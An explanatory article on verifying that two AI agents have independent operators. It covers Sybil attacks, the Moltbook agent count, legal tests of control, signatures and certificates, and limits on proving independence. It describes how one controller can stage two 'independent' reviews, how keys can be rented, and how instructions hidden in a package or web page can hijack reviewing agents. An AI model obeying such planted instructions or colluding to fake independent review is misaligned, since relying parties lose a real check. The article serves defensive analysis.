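# Verifying that two AI agents are run by independent operators

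## The question and the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can plan a task, act, look at the result and continue. People often want two agents so that they can get a second review, a second approval or a rival bid. The second agent adds a check only if someone else runs it. Verifying that two agents have independent operators means finding out whether someone else runs the second one.

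Suppose a company has instructed its agent to install a software package only after two independent reviews. Two other agents, X and Y, each review one package favourably. The company knows only their names, and the package's author might run both agents.

Suppose a careful reviewer overlooks malicious code one time in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will both overlook it about one time in a hundred, and the company hopes its rule will achieve this improvement. If the author runs X and Y and wants the package installed, both reviews will be favourable whatever the package contains, and adding more reviews from the same source would not help.

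### Who is in the scene

The company is the relying party, meaning that it needs to know whether two operators are independent and its own agent acts on the answer. X and Y are deployments. A deployment is one running AI agent together with its model, instructions, tools, keys and machine. Each deployment has an operator, the person or organisation that sets its instructions and can change or stop it. An operator may also have a controller, which is whoever can ultimately direct the operator, such as a parent company or an owner who acts through a nominee.

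If the package's author runs X and Y directly, the two deployments have one operator. If the author pays a friend to register Y in the friend's name and follow orders, there are two registered operators, but X and Y are still under common control because the same controller directs both, whatever names or keys they use. If Y's operator answers to nobody else but agrees with the author to approve the package, the two are colluding. Collusion is coordination between operators that have different controllers. It harms the company just as much, but even a perfect record of who owns whom would not reveal it. Independence is also a matter of degree, because separate firms can share a supplier, an investor or a model.

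The company sees only what X and Y send, so it has to consider that one operator may have produced everything about them, including their names, histories and apparent disagreements.

Sometimes X and Y need assurance about each other instead. For example, X's operator might publish a review only when a second, unrelated reviewer has examined the package, and Y's operator might have the same policy. Unlike the company, X's operator knows which agents it runs, so it can rule out at once that it is running Y. It may still not know whether its own parent company also directs Y's operator. The agent X has less information than its operator, because it has only its instructions and whatever it can look up, and an operator who runs both agents can write into X's instructions that Y is a stranger. Even if both reviewers are satisfied, the company can't be sure they are independent, because two operators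 who have checked each other honestly look the same from outside as one operator who has staged the check.

### Where the question comes up

Software teams have long required a second person to approve a change before it takes effect, and agents have begun to fill that role. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that counts an approval from Copilot, the code-hosting company's AI assistant, toward the number a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and Copilot's approval lapses if somebody adds code afterwards.

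GitHub also has a rule for the reverse case, where Copilot writes the change and a person reviews it. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person Copilot asks for a review may approve the work, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else must also approve. The rule seems to assume that whoever set the agent to work is not independent of the author. GitHub is well placed to apply it because Copilot runs on GitHub's own service, whereas the company in the example cannot observe X and Y in this way.

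SLSA, a standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, describes almost exactly the problem the company is worried about. In its example, an attacker proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. A variant involves a "trusted robot", an automated program that an organisation has authorised to take part in changing its code. Someone who controls both such a robot and a personal account already has the two approvals. The standard makes the software producer responsible for ensuring that nobody controls or influences several accounts with review rights. According to the standard, a common remedy is to bar robots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews. GitHub's new setting takes the opposite approach. That may be reasonable inside one organisation, which can keep a list of who controls which robot, but a company that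 takes reviews from strangers has no such list.

Corroboration raises the same problem, because an agent may treat a claim as better supported when several others repeat it. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes how an operator could exploit this by seeding a story through a few agents, then coordinating many more until separate personas seem to have reached a consensus. When agents read one another's messages, a single hostile agent may be enough to mislead them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, cites an experiment in which one persuasive hostile agent in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

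When one seller is behind several supposedly competing bids, the harm to the buyer is a higher price. For example, a buyer's agent might receive offers of 180, 190 and 200 for goods that cost 100 to supply, and accept 180 on the assumption that competition has lowered it. If one seller made all three offers, there was no competition, and the two higher offers were meant to make 180 look cheap. Reid and colleagues describe a single party that poses as many independent decision-makers to get around a marketplace's competition rules.

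Ratings and votes are even easier to inflate, because the system does the counting itself. In an example from the same report, one agent registers the identities A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with the fourth. D then looks like a well-regarded business to anyone who looks it up. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) describes how security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly did something similar in practice. He wrote an add-on for OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, put it in the public registry, inflated its download count, and watched unsuspecting users install it. The add-on only contacted his server, but it could have collected their data.

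Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one entity presents itself as several in a system that counts or compares participants. Reid and colleagues trace the classical form, in which the attacker makes up pseudonymous identities, to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who also examined how far such attacks can be prevented. They report that no reputation system in use in August 2026 had the identity infrastructure needed to resist one. Their general advice is to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile. That advice is sound, but it offers little to a company whose rule depends on believing what two strangers say.

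### The Moltbook count

The best-known figures on the ratio of AI agents to their owners come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found records of only about 17,000 owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

Wiz calculated that ratio, without any check by the site, by comparing the totals of two tables in Moltbook's database, one listing the agents and the other listing the owners, with more than 17,000 entries. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a key to the database in the code that the site sent to every browser. A key of that type is normally safe to publish, because rules inside the database limit what its holder can read. Moltbook had not set the rules, so the key gave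 access to everything. Wiz alerted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the maintainer closed both tables within two hours, though further repairs ran into the next morning.

Wiz found that Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could create agents and no way to establish whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Wiz cofounder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that "there was no verification of identity," as Satter reported in *Moltbook social media site for AI agents had big security hole*. Wiz's Gal Nagli said that his agent had registered 500,000 accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Moltbook, the ‘AI-only’ social network may actually be run by humans*.

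The ratio is an average, and Wiz did not publish how many agents each owner had. The two totals also don't establish Tran's claim that 1.5 million accounts "mapped to only 17,000 humans". An owner record held details such as an email address, a name and a handle on the social network X, so a person with two handles could presumably have been counted as two owners. The agent records also contained a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that registering an agent and claiming it were separate steps and that some of the 1.5 million may have had no recorded owner. Many agents were also idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 that posted or commented during its study period, some 12% of those registered.

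The average number of agents per owner is the wrong figure for somebody in the company's position anyway, because ownership may be very uneven. If each of 17,000 owners had exactly 88 agents, two agents picked at random would share an owner about once in 17,000 tries. But if Nagli's 500,000 accounts were among the 1.5 million, as his remark implies, one person held a third of the total, and two random picks would both be his about one time in nine. Activity was also concentrated. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to under a second, before the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. These odds also assume that reviewers are picked at random, whereas the author of a malicious package would choose them deliberately.

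Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, Meta's Vishal Shah describes the attraction as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study with data up to 29 March, could not determine whether a given agent ran by itself or had a person at the keyboard, because the site did not verify this. Even a registry that tied every agent to an owner account would not show whether two owner accounts belonged to one person.

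### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

Moltbook gave each agent an API key, a secret string that works like a password. The site stored every key in the open database, so any visitor could have posted as any agent.

A key pair removes the need for the shared secret. A program generates two linked values together, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder can give to anyone. The holder uses the private key to make signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has.

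A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify one exact version of a package. If the author swaps in new code after the reviews, the hash no longer matches, and the company's agent can tell that X and Y reviewed a different version. GitHub guards against the same swap when it cancels an approval after new code arrives.

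A signature ties a message to a key pair. X writes its review, includes the hash of the package, and runs the text through a signing program with its private key. The program produces a string of characters, the signature, which X sends with the review. The company's agent puts the review, the signature and X's public key into a checking program, which returns "no" if anyone has altered a word of the review or signed it with a different private key, and "yes" otherwise. X's private key never has to leave the place where its operator keeps it.

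A certificate is a statement about a public key, signed by a certifier, a third party that checks facts about an operator. A certificate for X might state that a particular public key belongs to a firm called Example Reviews Ltd, and that the statement holds until the end of the year. To check it, the company's agent needs the certifier's public key, obtained beforehand from a source it trusts. Web browsers do the same for websites, using a list of accepted certifiers that usually comes with the browser or the operating system. A certifier can also revoke a certificate early, for instance after a thief has copied the private key. Websites can get free certificates from Let's Encrypt, an automated certifier, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents.

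## What makes two operators independent

Suppose certifiers for agents did exist, and the company receives one certificate that ties X's key to Example Reviews Ltd and another that ties Y's key to Second Look Ltd. It now knows that two firms are responsible for the two reviews, but not whether one person owns both firms, whether Second Look took money from the package's author, or whether both firms ran the package through the same model and missed the same flaw. People use "independent" to mean the absence of one or another of these problems, and evidence that rules out one may leave the others open.

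### Five properties

A relying party may want up to five things to be true of X and Y.

1. Different keys: X and Y sign with different private keys.
2. Different legal entities: the two operators are separate people or separately registered organisations.
3. Different controllers: nobody can ultimately direct both operators.
4. No collusion: the operators have different controllers and have not coordinated their answers.
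5. No shared source of error: the two reviews do not depend on the same model, data or host, or on anything else that could make both wrong at once.

Agents with different keys may belong to the same legal entity, because the package's author can quickly generate a new key pair for each of a hundred agents. The author can also register two companies and own both, so agents run by different legal entities may still have the same controller. Two firms with unrelated owners can still collude, for instance if Second Look's owner agrees to approve this package in return for a favour later. Two honest firms that have never been in contact can both miss a piece of malicious code if they use the same model and it tends to misread code of that kind.

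A relying party also can't infer that two reviewers have separate controllers because their mistakes differ. If one honest operator reviews the package with two unrelated models, the two reviews may well contain different mistakes. That might be enough for a company that worries only about mistakes. If the company worries that the package's author is behind the reviews, using different models doesn't help, because the author can ignore what the models find and send two approvals.

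### How the law defines control

Lawmakers have had to define control for several purposes, and their definitions can give different answers about the same firm.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines control in Rule 405 (*Definitions of terms*, 2011) as the power, held directly or through others, to decide how a company is managed and what its policies are, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Two companies under common control are affiliates of each other. The definition does not specify a percentage of ownership. It is used partly to cover insiders who sell shares to the public. Securities Lawyer 101's *What Is a Control Person?* explains that affiliates and control persons face requirements that other sellers do not. Under a narrower definition, a founder might give up most of his voting shares, keep running the company by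 contract, and sell his remaining shares as if he were an ordinary investor.

A definition of control without a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. Under a companion rule, reproduced as CustomsMobile's *Disclaimer of control*, a company may disclaim control where it is "open to reasonable doubt", but must state the relevant facts. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control Part II*, sorts the approaches to control without a majority stake into a functional school and a formal one. Broadly, the functional school looks at who gets their way in practice, and the formal school at who holds the legal rights.

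The US rules for reviewing foreign investment define control even more broadly. They are meant to catch foreign buyers who gain a say over important decisions at American businesses without buying a majority. Under the eCFR's *Control*, an entry in the government's online edition of federal regulations, the power to make those decisions counts as control "whether or not exercised", and it can come from "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert". The last phrase covers some of what the list above calls collusion.

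US sanctions rules use an ownership test that a bank can calculate. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people whose property Americans must freeze, known as blocked persons, and a blocked person might try to trade through an unlisted company. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on the list. In most sanctions programmes, a company that blocked persons control but own less of is not blocked automatically, though OFAC advises caution and may list it later.

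The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports in September 2025 and then suspended it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* describes the gap the rule was meant to close, which was that a legally distinct subsidiary could escape the restrictions on its parent if no list named the subsidiary. Under the rule, the restrictions would also apply to a subsidiary in which two listed firms held 30 and 20 percent, because their stakes add up to 50. Adding up the stakes of unrelated owners makes sense when the aim is to keep goods or money from all of them. The total is weaker evidence of control, because two minority owners who have never spoken may not be able to direct the subsidiary.

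People can also arrange their ownership to avoid a fixed threshold. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes blocked persons who gave up their property "on paper only". One put his private jet into a trust whose sole beneficiary was his wife, and kept travelling in the jet. A company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated with a new name and new nominal owners and kept operating as before. OFAC lists warning signs, including transfers to relatives, prices that make no commercial sense, new owners with no experience of the business, and vague answers about who is involved. It adds that no factor, alone or in combination, determines whether a transaction is a sham. The advisory does not have the force of law, but the law firm Davis Polk argues that it erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control that the 50 percent rule provided.

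The package author's friend, who registers Y in his own name and follows the author's orders, is the same sort of nominee. Anyone who checks the ownership of Y's operator will find that the friend owns all of it.

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify the people behind a company, its beneficial owners. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, explains that banks at the time did not have to know who owned or controlled their corporate customers, so criminals could use companies to enter the financial system anonymously. The rule, as it stands in the eCFR, covers each individual who directly or indirectly owns "25 percent or more of the equity interests" in the company, plus one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a senior manager.

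The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), on money laundering and terrorist financing, has the same threshold. Its *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) counts anyone with "25 % or more of the shares or voting rights" as a beneficial owner, and it calculates indirect stakes by multiplying the percentages along a chain of companies. The law firm KG Legal gives the example of a person who owns 80 percent of a company that owns 25 percent of another. The person's indirect stake is 80% × 25% = 20%, which is under the threshold, but they decide how the company in the middle votes. *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024), reproduced by Better Regulation, covers such chains by including people who control a company with a direct ownership interest. The EU rules also recognise control by other means,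 and KG Legal mentions the right to appoint most of the board, informal agreements and family relationships.

These definitions can give different results for the same firm. Suppose the package's author owns 30 percent of Second Look Ltd and has a contract that lets him choose its manager and dictate its policies. He controls the firm under the SEC's definition, and he is a beneficial owner under anti-money-laundering rules because his stake exceeds 25 percent. If he were a blocked person, however, OFAC's 50 percent rule would not automatically block the firm. If he reduced his stake to 10 percent but kept the contract, an American bank might record only the manager he picked.

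The SEC's definition is the best one for the company relying on X and Y, because the company needs to know whether the author can dictate what a reviewer does. Percentages are easier to check, so a certifier is likely to check those. But there may be no way to look up the owners, especially since August 2026, when FinCEN permanently ended the requirement that US companies report them.

### Five hard cases

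In each of the following cases X and Y have different keys and their operators are different legal entities.

| Case | Different controllers | No collusion | No shared source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries of one parent | No | Does not arise | Doubtful |
| Two clients of one agent-hosting platform | Yes, but the host can interfere | Yes | No |
| One operator takes a bribe | Usually | No | Possible, but no help |
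| An attacker hijacks one agent | Yes, but one has lost its agent | Yes | Depends on the attack |
| Two rivals use the same model | Yes | Yes | No |

Two subsidiaries of one parent are under common control even if they have separate offices and staff and compete for customers. The foreign-investment rule counts power "whether or not exercised", so by that standard they are under common control even if the parent has never interfered. That standard seems right for a reviewer, since the parent might interfere for the first time when one of its own packages comes up for review.

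Beneficial-ownership records could miss this case. Suppose ten people each own a tenth of the parent. None of them reaches 25 percent, so under the American bank rule each subsidiary might name only its own manager. The company would see a different name for each firm and might conclude that the two are unrelated.

Two clients of one agent-hosting platform are harder to classify. The platform runs both agents on its machines and, depending on how it built the service, may be able to read their keys, alter their instructions or stop them. It has no power over how either client is managed, so it would not be their controller under any of the legal definitions, but it may have as much power over the two reviews as a controller would. If the platform has no interest in the package under review, the company can treat the platform as a shared source of error, because a fault or break-in there could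 affect both reviews. If the platform wrote the package, the company should treat X and Y as if they were under common control.

A bribed operator usually keeps its own controller. If the author pays Second Look once to approve one package, the two have colluded, but Second Look can still refuse next time. If the author pays a monthly retainer and has the right to dictate every review, he arguably has the power to direct the firm "by contract", which makes the arrangement common control. A contract may leave a trace in a firm's records, but a single cash payment probably won't.

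An agent can be hijacked without its operator doing anything wrong. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes an agent as an assemblage of parts, including the model, instructions, permitted tools and memory, any of which may change its behaviour, and describes its persona as open to attack. An attacker could therefore take over Y's review without access to Y's key, for instance by planting hidden instructions in a web page that Y reads. Y's operator would still own the firm and be able to switch Y off, but the attacker would decide what Y does in that review. Legal tests of control can't reveal this, because they concern power over a firm and the attacker has power only over software.

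The author might also hide the instructions in the package itself. Both agents would read them, and both might obey. The company would then receive two approvals dictated by the author, even though the operators are honest, unrelated and unaware of each other.

When two rival firms run agents on the same model, it is easy to believe that the agents have different controllers and are not colluding, since each firm would gain by catching the other's mistakes. The agents may still make the same mistakes. The firms can reduce this overlap by giving the model different instructions, tools and reference material, but the model's own weaknesses will affect both agents. Detecting that two agents share a model is a separate problem, and the firms may not want to disclose which model they use.

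### What a second approval is worth

A small calculation shows how much the company loses when it is wrong about independence. Suppose the company starts with even odds that the package is sound. Each reviewer says "sound" with probability 0.8 if the package is sound and 0.2 if it is not.

Suppose X and Y each approve 80 percent of sound packages and 20 percent of unsound ones, and a package is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If X approves a package, the odds that it is sound rise to 4 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 80 percent. If Y's mistakes are independent of X's, both will approve a sound package with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unsound one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so approval from both raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If Y only copies X, Y's approval is certain once X has approved, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

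Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that X and Y have a common controller who always approves. The probability of two approvals becomes

- for a sound package: 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.676
- for an unsound package: 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136

and the odds are 0.676 ÷ 0.136, or about 5 to 1. A fairly small doubt about who runs the agents has removed most of what the second review added. The reason is that two honest reviewers would both approve an unsound package only 4 percent of the time, so even a 10 percent chance of a fraud that always succeeds becomes the most likely explanation for two wrong approvals.

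| Chance of a common controller who always approves | Odds that the package is sound after two approvals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 |
| 1% | 13 to 1 |
| 5% | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 5 to 1 |
| 14% | 4 to 1 |
| 20% | 3 to 1 |

At about 14 percent, the two approvals provide no more evidence than one approval from a reviewer the company knows is honest. Duplication without bad intent does much less harm. A 10 percent chance that Y honestly repeats X's opinion lowers the odds only to about 12 to 1.

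Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of shared control. If ten agents all approve a package, and there is still a 10 percent chance that one controller runs them all, the odds that the package is sound are about 2 to 1, which is lower than after two approvals. Ten honest reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time would all approve a sound package only about one time in nine, so a unanimous result is a reason to suspect that someone arranged it.

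These figures assume that staged reviews are equally common for sound and unsound packages, but the author of a malicious package has more reason to stage them. If half of all unsound packages came with staged approvals and no sound ones did, two approvals would give odds of 0.64 ÷ 0.52, barely better than even. The company therefore needs to know how often people who submit bad packages can stage approvals without being caught. An average over all packages could look reassuring even if these people often succeed.

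### Reports that share a source

Marc Bara of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya studies the gap between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). The paper starts from the point that an additional agent does not necessarily add an observation. For example, a reader may receive predictions from three analysts that a firm will default. One analyst may have looked at the firm's accounts, another at its bank payments and the third at its suppliers, or all three may have read the same credit-rating report.

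Bara calls an extra report an epistemic Sybil extension if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already in hand. In symbols, the condition is

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where Θ is the unknown fact (here, whether the package is sound), R is the set of reports received so far, and Z is the new one. I(Θ; Z | R) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z tells a reader about Θ once the reader knows R. When it is zero, a reader who already has R should not change the odds at all on receiving Z. The wording, the name on the report and the argument in it make no difference.

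This is a property of information and is not directly connected to who runs the agents. Two agents run by the same operator may produce two useful reports if they examine different evidence. Even operators who have never met may produce an epistemic Sybil extension if one only paraphrases what the other has published. Of the five properties, the paper is mainly relevant to the absence of a shared source of error.

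Under Bara's second definition, a method of combining reports is epistemic-Sybil-resistant if adding such an empty report never changes its result. The definition is relative to the information the method is given, which might be only the reports, or might also include an authenticated record of the sources behind each one, the full chain of steps from source to report, or a statistical model of how the reports depend on each other.

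Bara's Theorem 1 concerns a reader who sees only the reports. Take a fact that is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports that are each right with probability p, where p is more than one half. Both reports say "true". In one possible world the second report is an exact copy of the first, and the correct probability that the fact is true is p. In the other world the two reports err independently, and the correct probability is

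p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is higher. With p = 0.8 the two answers are 80 percent and about 94 percent, the same 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 as before. The reader sees identical reports in both worlds and has to give a single answer, so the answer must be wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise lies halfway between the two, about 7 percentage points from each. Choosing answers at random does no better on average. It follows that no method working from the reports alone can both ignore every copy and give full credit to every genuine second opinion.

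The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers only two reports, each with two possible values, and the reader knows how accurate they are, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. It also assumes that the reports are either perfect copies or completely independent, and that the reader has no information about which is more likely. A reader who could estimate the chance of copying could work out a sensible answer, as in the calculation with a 10 percent chance of a common controller, but the estimate would have to come from something other than the two reports.

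The theorem also covers only a single pair of reports, whereas a company might have seen X and Y review hundreds of packages. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time would disagree on about a third of them, while two exact copies would never disagree. A company with a long record could therefore detect a careless copyist, but not a controller who runs both agents and makes them disagree about a third of the time. The theorem also assumes a mild case, because the copied report in Bara's model is still right 80 percent of the time, whereas a controller who approves everything supplies no information.

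A second reviewer who reads the same document as the first can still add information if the two miss different things. Bara shows that this gain has a ceiling, because no number of readings can extract more about the truth than the document contains. In his model, m reports count as m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten reports therefore count as ten if ρ is zero, but only as one if ρ is one.

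Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and had to estimate each company's quarterly revenue from three figures, two of which it had to calculate. A simple method then combined the estimates as if they were independent and produced a range that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26 percent, because the range had become much narrower without the combined estimate becoming much more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the simple method and one that took account of the sources both produced ranges that contained the true value about 93 percent of the time.

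The most important result for two rivals using one model is that the model made similar mistakes each time it read the same memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. With Bara's estimates, the formula gives 32 readings of one memo the value of about 1.2 independent reports, compared with nearly 3 if the errors had been unrelated. But the evidence is narrow. All the memos were artificial, and Bara used only one model, so the experiment cannot show how much a reviewer would gain by switching to another developer's. He also decided to test for correlated errors only after a simpler statistical model had failed to fit, though he estimated the correlation on separate data.

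The way reports are written may not reveal a shared source, because an author who writes both X's and Y's reviews can easily vary the style. Bara tested a filter that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations and counts each group as one source, giving it four reports at a time. Rewriting the explanations in different vocabulary, with the estimates unchanged, raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04. This was a deliberately artificial test of one filter, and others might do better.

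A record of where each report came from would help more, but only to a point. Bara points out that even if two reports list entirely different sources, those sources may share an origin that nobody recorded. The model itself can be such an origin, since it carries information from its training into everything it writes. A reviewer who gets more credit for appearing independent also has a reason to leave shared sources out of the record. Bara leaves open how to design a system that removes this incentive.

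## What signatures prove, and why two keys can have one owner

X and Y could each sign a list of the sources they used and a statement that they have no connection with each other. If the company's agent checked both signatures and found them valid, it would know that somebody able to use X's private key signed one list and somebody able to use Y's signed the other. If the package's author generated both keys, the author signed both lists.

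### What a valid signature establishes

Cryptographers call a signature method unforgeable if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after collecting signatures on as many other messages as they like. Nobody has found a practical way to forge signatures made with commonly used methods. If the signature on X's review matches X's public key, a person or program able to use the private key signed exactly that text.

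The signature alone doesn't show when X signed the review, because anyone can store an old signed message and send it again. The company's agent can guard against this by including a new random number in its request and requiring X to sign that number together with the review. A signed answer containing that number must be newer than the request.

A signature also doesn't make the text true. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign records of what its agents do, but note that a signed record commits the signer to its accuracy without proving that the action took place. That commitment is still useful because if X approves a package that turns out to be malicious, X's operator can't easily claim that X never approved it.

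A valid signature leaves open who can use the key, how many people can use it, and who directs them.

A public key doesn't contain its owner's name. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes how investigators might trace signatures from an unauthorised purchase, through a chain of delegations, to a master key and the person behind it. The signatures can lead them only to the master key. To identify the person, they also need a reliable record of who holds that key, made by someone other than the holder. Even a record that was correct when made may be out of date if a thief has since copied the key.

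Anyone who holds a key can copy it, so the number of people who can use it is uncertain. An operator can start a hundred copies of X that all sign with one key, and *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, notes that an agent's credential cannot prove that its identity is unique across copies. Sharing a key with strangers used to be risky, because anyone who has the key can sign anything with it. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes software that removes much of that risk for cryptocurrency accounts. The software generates the private key inside a protected part of a chip, where even the account's owner cannot read it, and signs for different people according to agreed rules. An owner can rent out an account for a limited purpose, such as casting one vote, and the software stops the owner from voting in the meantime. The public record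 shows no direct sign of the arrangement.

A reviewer with a good reputation could presumably rent out its key in the same way, and the package's author might rent the key for a single approval. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen and colleagues, 2023) discusses a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that somebody has seen the whole private key, or could have, so no software can be enforcing limits on its use. This would rule out the rental scheme. It would not stop a holder from giving a friend a copy of the key, and one person can have complete knowledge of any number of keys.

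Finally, the person or agent using the key may be following someone else's orders. The friend who registered Y for the package's author may be the only person with Y's key and still sign whatever the author tells him to. An agent that has obeyed hidden instructions in a web page will also sign its review with the correct key. *AI Identity* finds that identity systems cannot detect such a change of control mid-session.

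### One controller running both agents

There is a general argument that no test can settle the matter if it relies only on what X and Y can produce by themselves. In such a test, the company might question them, set them tasks or have them prove things to each other. The argument has four premises.

1. The company decides whether to accept X and Y as independent using only the messages it receives and perhaps some random choices of its own.
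2. Two honest, independent operators can take the test by each running a program. The programs may generate keys, sign statements, answer questions and send each other messages, but they need nothing that an operator couldn't make or run unaided.
3. One controller can run both programs at the same time, with separate keys and separate random numbers, and pass messages between them.
4. The messages that reach the company are the same whether one person or two people own the programs.

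Let c be the probability that the company accepts two honest, independent operators. If one controller runs both of their programs, the company receives the same messages with the same probabilities, so it accepts with probability c again. A controller who knows a better trick can use that instead, so

P(accept | one controller) ≥ c

A test that accepts 95 percent of independent pairs will therefore also accept at least 95 percent of controllers who use this method. If the company made the test strict enough that only 5 percent of these controllers passed, at most 5 percent of independent pairs would pass, which is no better than accepting one pair in twenty at random.

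The same result can be put in terms of odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Here it is

P(messages | two independent operators) ÷ P(messages | one controller running both programs) = 1

The company updates its odds by multiplying them by this ratio. If it started with a 10 percent chance of common control, its odds were 9 to 1 in favour of independence, and they are still 9 to 1 after the test.

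The ratio is 1 only for a controller who runs both programs properly. Some controllers will be careless and, for example, use the same key for both agents. If half of all controllers always fail for such reasons, and the other half pass as often as independent operators do, a pass doubles the odds of independence from 9:1 to 18:1, so simple checks are worth making. But running the second program properly takes almost no effort, and a person who has gone to the trouble of writing a malicious package is likely to do it.

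The author can have X and Y review other people's packages honestly for months, using two unrelated models and with the usual disagreements. During that time, the company will see exactly what it would see from two independent reviewers. Both agents can then approve the author's bad package, which honest reviewers would usually reject. The company can't recognise these approvals as false unless it already knows that the package is bad, in which case it didn't need the reviews.

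Three common suggestions for improving the test all leave the argument intact.

- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that they know a secret with a certain property without revealing the secret. X and Y could prove, for instance, that they hold different private keys. The author can generate two different keys and give both proofs truthfully. Operators can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show facts about certificates while hiding their names, but then the company is relying on the certifier's check, and the proof only keeps the details private.
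- **Signed declarations.** Each operator could sign a statement that it has no connection with the other. The author can sign two such statements. They may make it easier to sue him later, but only if somebody can find him and a court will hear the case.
- **Longer exchanges.** The company could ask a thousand questions instead of ten. The author keeps both programs running, so each answer has the same probability as it would from independent operators, given everything said so far. Multiplying a thousand ratios of 1 still gives 1.

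The company can't stop X and Y from consulting each other between questions, because it doesn't control the machines they run on. Police learn something by questioning two suspects separately because the police control the rooms, so the suspects can't agree on an answer to an unexpected question.

### What the argument assumes

The argument fails if X and Y must show the company something that one controller can't supply twice, or if the company can see more than X and Y choose to send. It therefore depends on four assumptions, and each practical method of checking independence drops at least one of them.

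| Assumption | What changes if it is false | Methods that depend on this |
|---|---|---|
| No outside issuer | An operator needs a document that somebody else decides whether to give | Certificates and ownership records |
| No special hardware | A chip can report facts that its user cannot easily fake | Remote attestation |
| No resource limit | A second identity costs money, computing power or another person's time | Deposits, puzzles, checks for unique persons |
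| No outside observation | The company learns things that X and Y did not send | Payment records, network data, behaviour seen elsewhere |

An existing relationship can also serve as an outside source. If the company has worked with Second Look Ltd for ten years and received its public key in person, it has done a certifier's job for itself. When a message signed with that key arrives over the internet, the company can apply what it learned in person to the message.

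A method that removes an assumption may still fail. If the author can get two certificates as easily as two unrelated firms can, the likelihood ratio is again 1. If independent pairs pass a test with probability c and pairs under common control pass with probability d, the ratio for a pass is c ÷ d. Suppose a certifier passes 95 percent of independent pairs but only 9.5 percent of pairs under common control. The ratio is 10, so the company's odds that the reviewers are independent rise from 9:1 to 90:1, which leaves about a 1 percent chance of common control. Two approvals would then put the odds that the package is sound at about 13:1, compared with 5:1 before the check and 16:1 for reviewers who are certainly independent. So a method can be useful even if some pairs under common control pass, as long as independent pairs pass much more often.

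### Proving common control

Proving that two agents have the same operator is much easier than proving that their operators are independent. The operator signs a statement such as "these two public keys belong to one operator" with both private keys, and anyone can check the two signatures without a certifier.

Both signatures are necessary, because otherwise anyone could claim a connection with a stranger. Two separate operators could agree to sign a false claim of connection, but they would usually gain nothing by it, and if they cooperate that closely, the company has good reason to count them as one.

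Signing a joint statement is useful evidence of common control because a single controller can do it easily and strangers normally wouldn't. There is no matching proof of separateness. It would have to be something that two strangers can do and a single controller can't, but a single controller can do anything that two strangers can do without outside help.
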